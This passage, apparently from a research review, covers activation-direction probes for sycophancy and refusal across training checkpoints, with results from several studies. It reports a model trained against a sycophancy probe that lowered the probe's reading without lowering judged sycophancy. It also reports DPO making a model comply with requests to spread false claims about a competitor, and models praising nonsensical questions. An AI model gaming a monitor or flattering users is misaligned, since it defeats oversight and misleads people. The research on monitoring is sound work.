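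The sycophancy vector failed as a monitor here, although it had passed a steering test beforehand, in which adding it at twice its raw length raised the judged sycophancy of answers to separate questions from 4 to 90. When the vector's projection became part of the reward, training lowered the projection by more than a standard deviation without a significant change in the judge's score. About 73% of that drop came from changes in the text and the rest from changes inside the model.

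The results come from one model and one task, and the project repeated only the version with the judge's penalty. The project also describes the vector inconsistently, as an average of activations over the response in one passage and as the last token's activations in another. The results are therefore a counterexample to the idea that a vector that steers well must also track behavior, but they can't show how often such vectors fail to track it.

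### Projecting training data onto a sycophancy direction

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked which training stage makes models sycophantic. They tested checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on three benchmarks. Separately, they computed a supplied-answer direction from 450 multiple-choice questions, in which the answer letter either agreed or disagreed with the user's stated opinion. They then scored samples of the training data by

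s(x) = (h(x) − μ) · v/‖v‖

Here h(x) is the average activation over a training example, and μ is the average over all the sampled data for that model. A positive score means the example lies further along the sycophancy direction than average.

The table compares the scores from each final model with the changes in behavior. For preference training, the average covers the accepted replies. The last three columns give changes in percentage points from the base model to the SFT model, or from the SFT model to the preference-trained one.

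| Model and stage | Average score of training data | Giving up correct answers | Agreeing with opinions | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, SFT | +0.025 | −12.5 | +20.4 | +35.4 |
| SmolLM3, preference training | +0.025 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3, SFT | +0.052 | −17.9 | +8.0 | +31.0 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | +0.066 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | +0.014 | −8.1 | +12.7 | +27.0 |
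| Tülu 3, preference training | +0.001 | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

The models' behavior supports Yang and colleagues' main conclusion that most of the sycophancy is already present after SFT. The SFT models scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models on every benchmark. But much of the SFT data came from other models that were preference-trained, so preference training may still have contributed indirectly to the sycophancy.

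The projections are much weaker evidence. In SmolLM3, the data for both stages had the same average score, but agreement with opinions rose by 20 points in one stage and did not rise in the other. The three benchmarks also give conflicting results for SFT, so no single score could match them all. The measured effect of SFT also depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. After an extra training stage before SFT, SmolLM3 gave up correct answers only 24.5% of the time. Compared with that checkpoint, SFT raised this rate by about 29 points.

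For preference training, the difference between accepted and rejected replies should matter more than the average, because the model learns from that difference. The accepted replies scored higher than the rejected ones by 0.025 in SmolLM3, 0.020 in OLMo 3 and 0.021 in Tülu 3. SmolLM3 had the largest difference, but its sycophancy didn't rise on any benchmark. Yang and colleagues point out that the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. This shows greater exposure to SFT data, but a model doesn't learn the same amount from imitating an example as from comparing a pair.

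The direction also appears to pick up features unrelated to sycophancy. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset consists of math word problems, a typical one being about the weight of a farmer's cows. In SmolLM3, summaries score highest, including one about a man pleased with some progress. Yang and colleagues found that high-scoring datasets often contain positive words and named people, and that answers of only one or two tokens can get extreme scores. Human-written Reddit replies scored well below even ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the scores partly reflect whether text is written in the style of an AI assistant.

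Strong steering in either direction lowered the probability that SmolLM3 chose the sycophantic option, from 83% to 57% one way and 65% the other. Most of the questions offered "Agree" as option A and "Disagree" as option B, and steering toward sycophancy pushed the model toward A even when disagreeing would have pleased the user. Swapping the options reversed this push but weakened it, so the sycophancy direction seems to promote the word "Agree" and, to a lesser extent, the letter A.

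In open-ended answers, the same direction raised SmolLM3's judged sycophancy from 23 to 50 out of 100, while three random directions raised it by only 4 points on average. But every prompt asked the model to agree with something dubious, so a direction for agreement would also have raised the score.

### Tracing new compliance to preference data

Preference training can also weaken refusal. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B with the DPO version trained from it. Both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also limited the message to 50 words, the SFT model still refused, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time.

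The researchers found 150 prompts where only the DPO model complied, and only when the request included a constraint on form. They ran both models' responses through the SFT model and took the direction to be that model's average activation on the harmful answers minus its average on the refusals. The contrast is natural but uses the same prompts on both sides, so differences in topic largely cancel. However, the responses come from different versions of the model, so the direction may also include other changes from DPO, such as length and style.

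Steering the SFT model with this direction made it comply with harmful requests that included a constraint, but had almost no effect on its responses to the same requests without one. By contrast, the instructed compliance vector that Zhong and Li tested removed refusals of harmful requests in general. The natural direction may have captured the narrower behavior that training produced, or the constraint may have brought the SFT model closer to complying, so that moderate steering was enough. Testing an instructed compliance vector on the same model and prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

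Because the researchers built this direction from that change, the new responses to those 150 prompts must project higher onto it on average. They used the training data for an independent test. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the accepted response's, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched the direction. In the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

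They then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. On 120 separate prompts, removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a language model or by a method based on training gradients. Those two methods did better at the smallest number of pairs removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%. Swapping also teaches the model to refuse in those cases, so the extra reduction doesn't necessarily mean the original pairs had a larger effect. Removing and swapping pairs both slightly increased over-refusal.

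Retraining is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the flagged pairs helped cause the new behavior. It doesn't show that the direction represents only compliance, since a direction that merely separates refusals from other text might also find many of these pairs. Success with refusal also doesn't guarantee success with other traits. As described earlier, removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy direction that included spoken agreement barely reduced sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B.

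The OLMo 2 experiments also show that much else changes during DPO. When Goodfire grouped ordinary prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their activation differences, some groups reflected formatting or longer greetings. Another group matched training pairs that favored refusal with prompts on which the model had learned to comply. So finding data related to a change doesn't show which way that data pushed the model.

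### What checkpoints can show

If projections onto a direction match behavior across checkpoints, the direction could be useful for monitoring that training run. The match is only weak evidence that the direction represents the trait, because training changes many things at once. For example, if sycophancy and response length both rise at every stage, projections that track only length will have a perfect rank correlation with sycophancy.

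With few checkpoints, a trait direction can easily appear to track a behavior by chance. Two unrelated quantities have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four checkpoints in the same order, even if neither has a trend. Among 240 independent trait directions, about ten would be expected to match the behavior's order by accident. A match is more convincing if it holds for responses of similar length, if directions for other traits don't match as well, and if projections also predict which individual responses show the behavior.

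An average can also hide a real change. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examined the preference data behind OLMo 3 and used concepts represented inside a model to predict what DPO would teach it. Overall sycophancy hardly changed after DPO, consistent with the small increases that Yang and colleagues found with OLMo 3. But the trained model had started praising users for nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. Averaging a direction's projections over ordinary conversations could hide this change, even if the direction detected the praise perfectly.

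Training can also change the direction itself. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the refusal direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and found that it moved in all of them, with the largest shift early in training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared the refusal directions of fine-tuned models with those of the chat models they came from. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in one model family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in another, but it was only weakly related to how much safety the models had lost. Some models became less safe even though their refusal direction hardly moved.

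Researchers who follow a trait through training have to choose between keeping the original direction and computing a new one. A new direction may better match how the model now represents the trait, but its projections aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The choice can affect the results considerably. When Yang and colleagues ranked Tülu 3's training datasets with directions from the base and final models, each applied to its own model's activations, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91.
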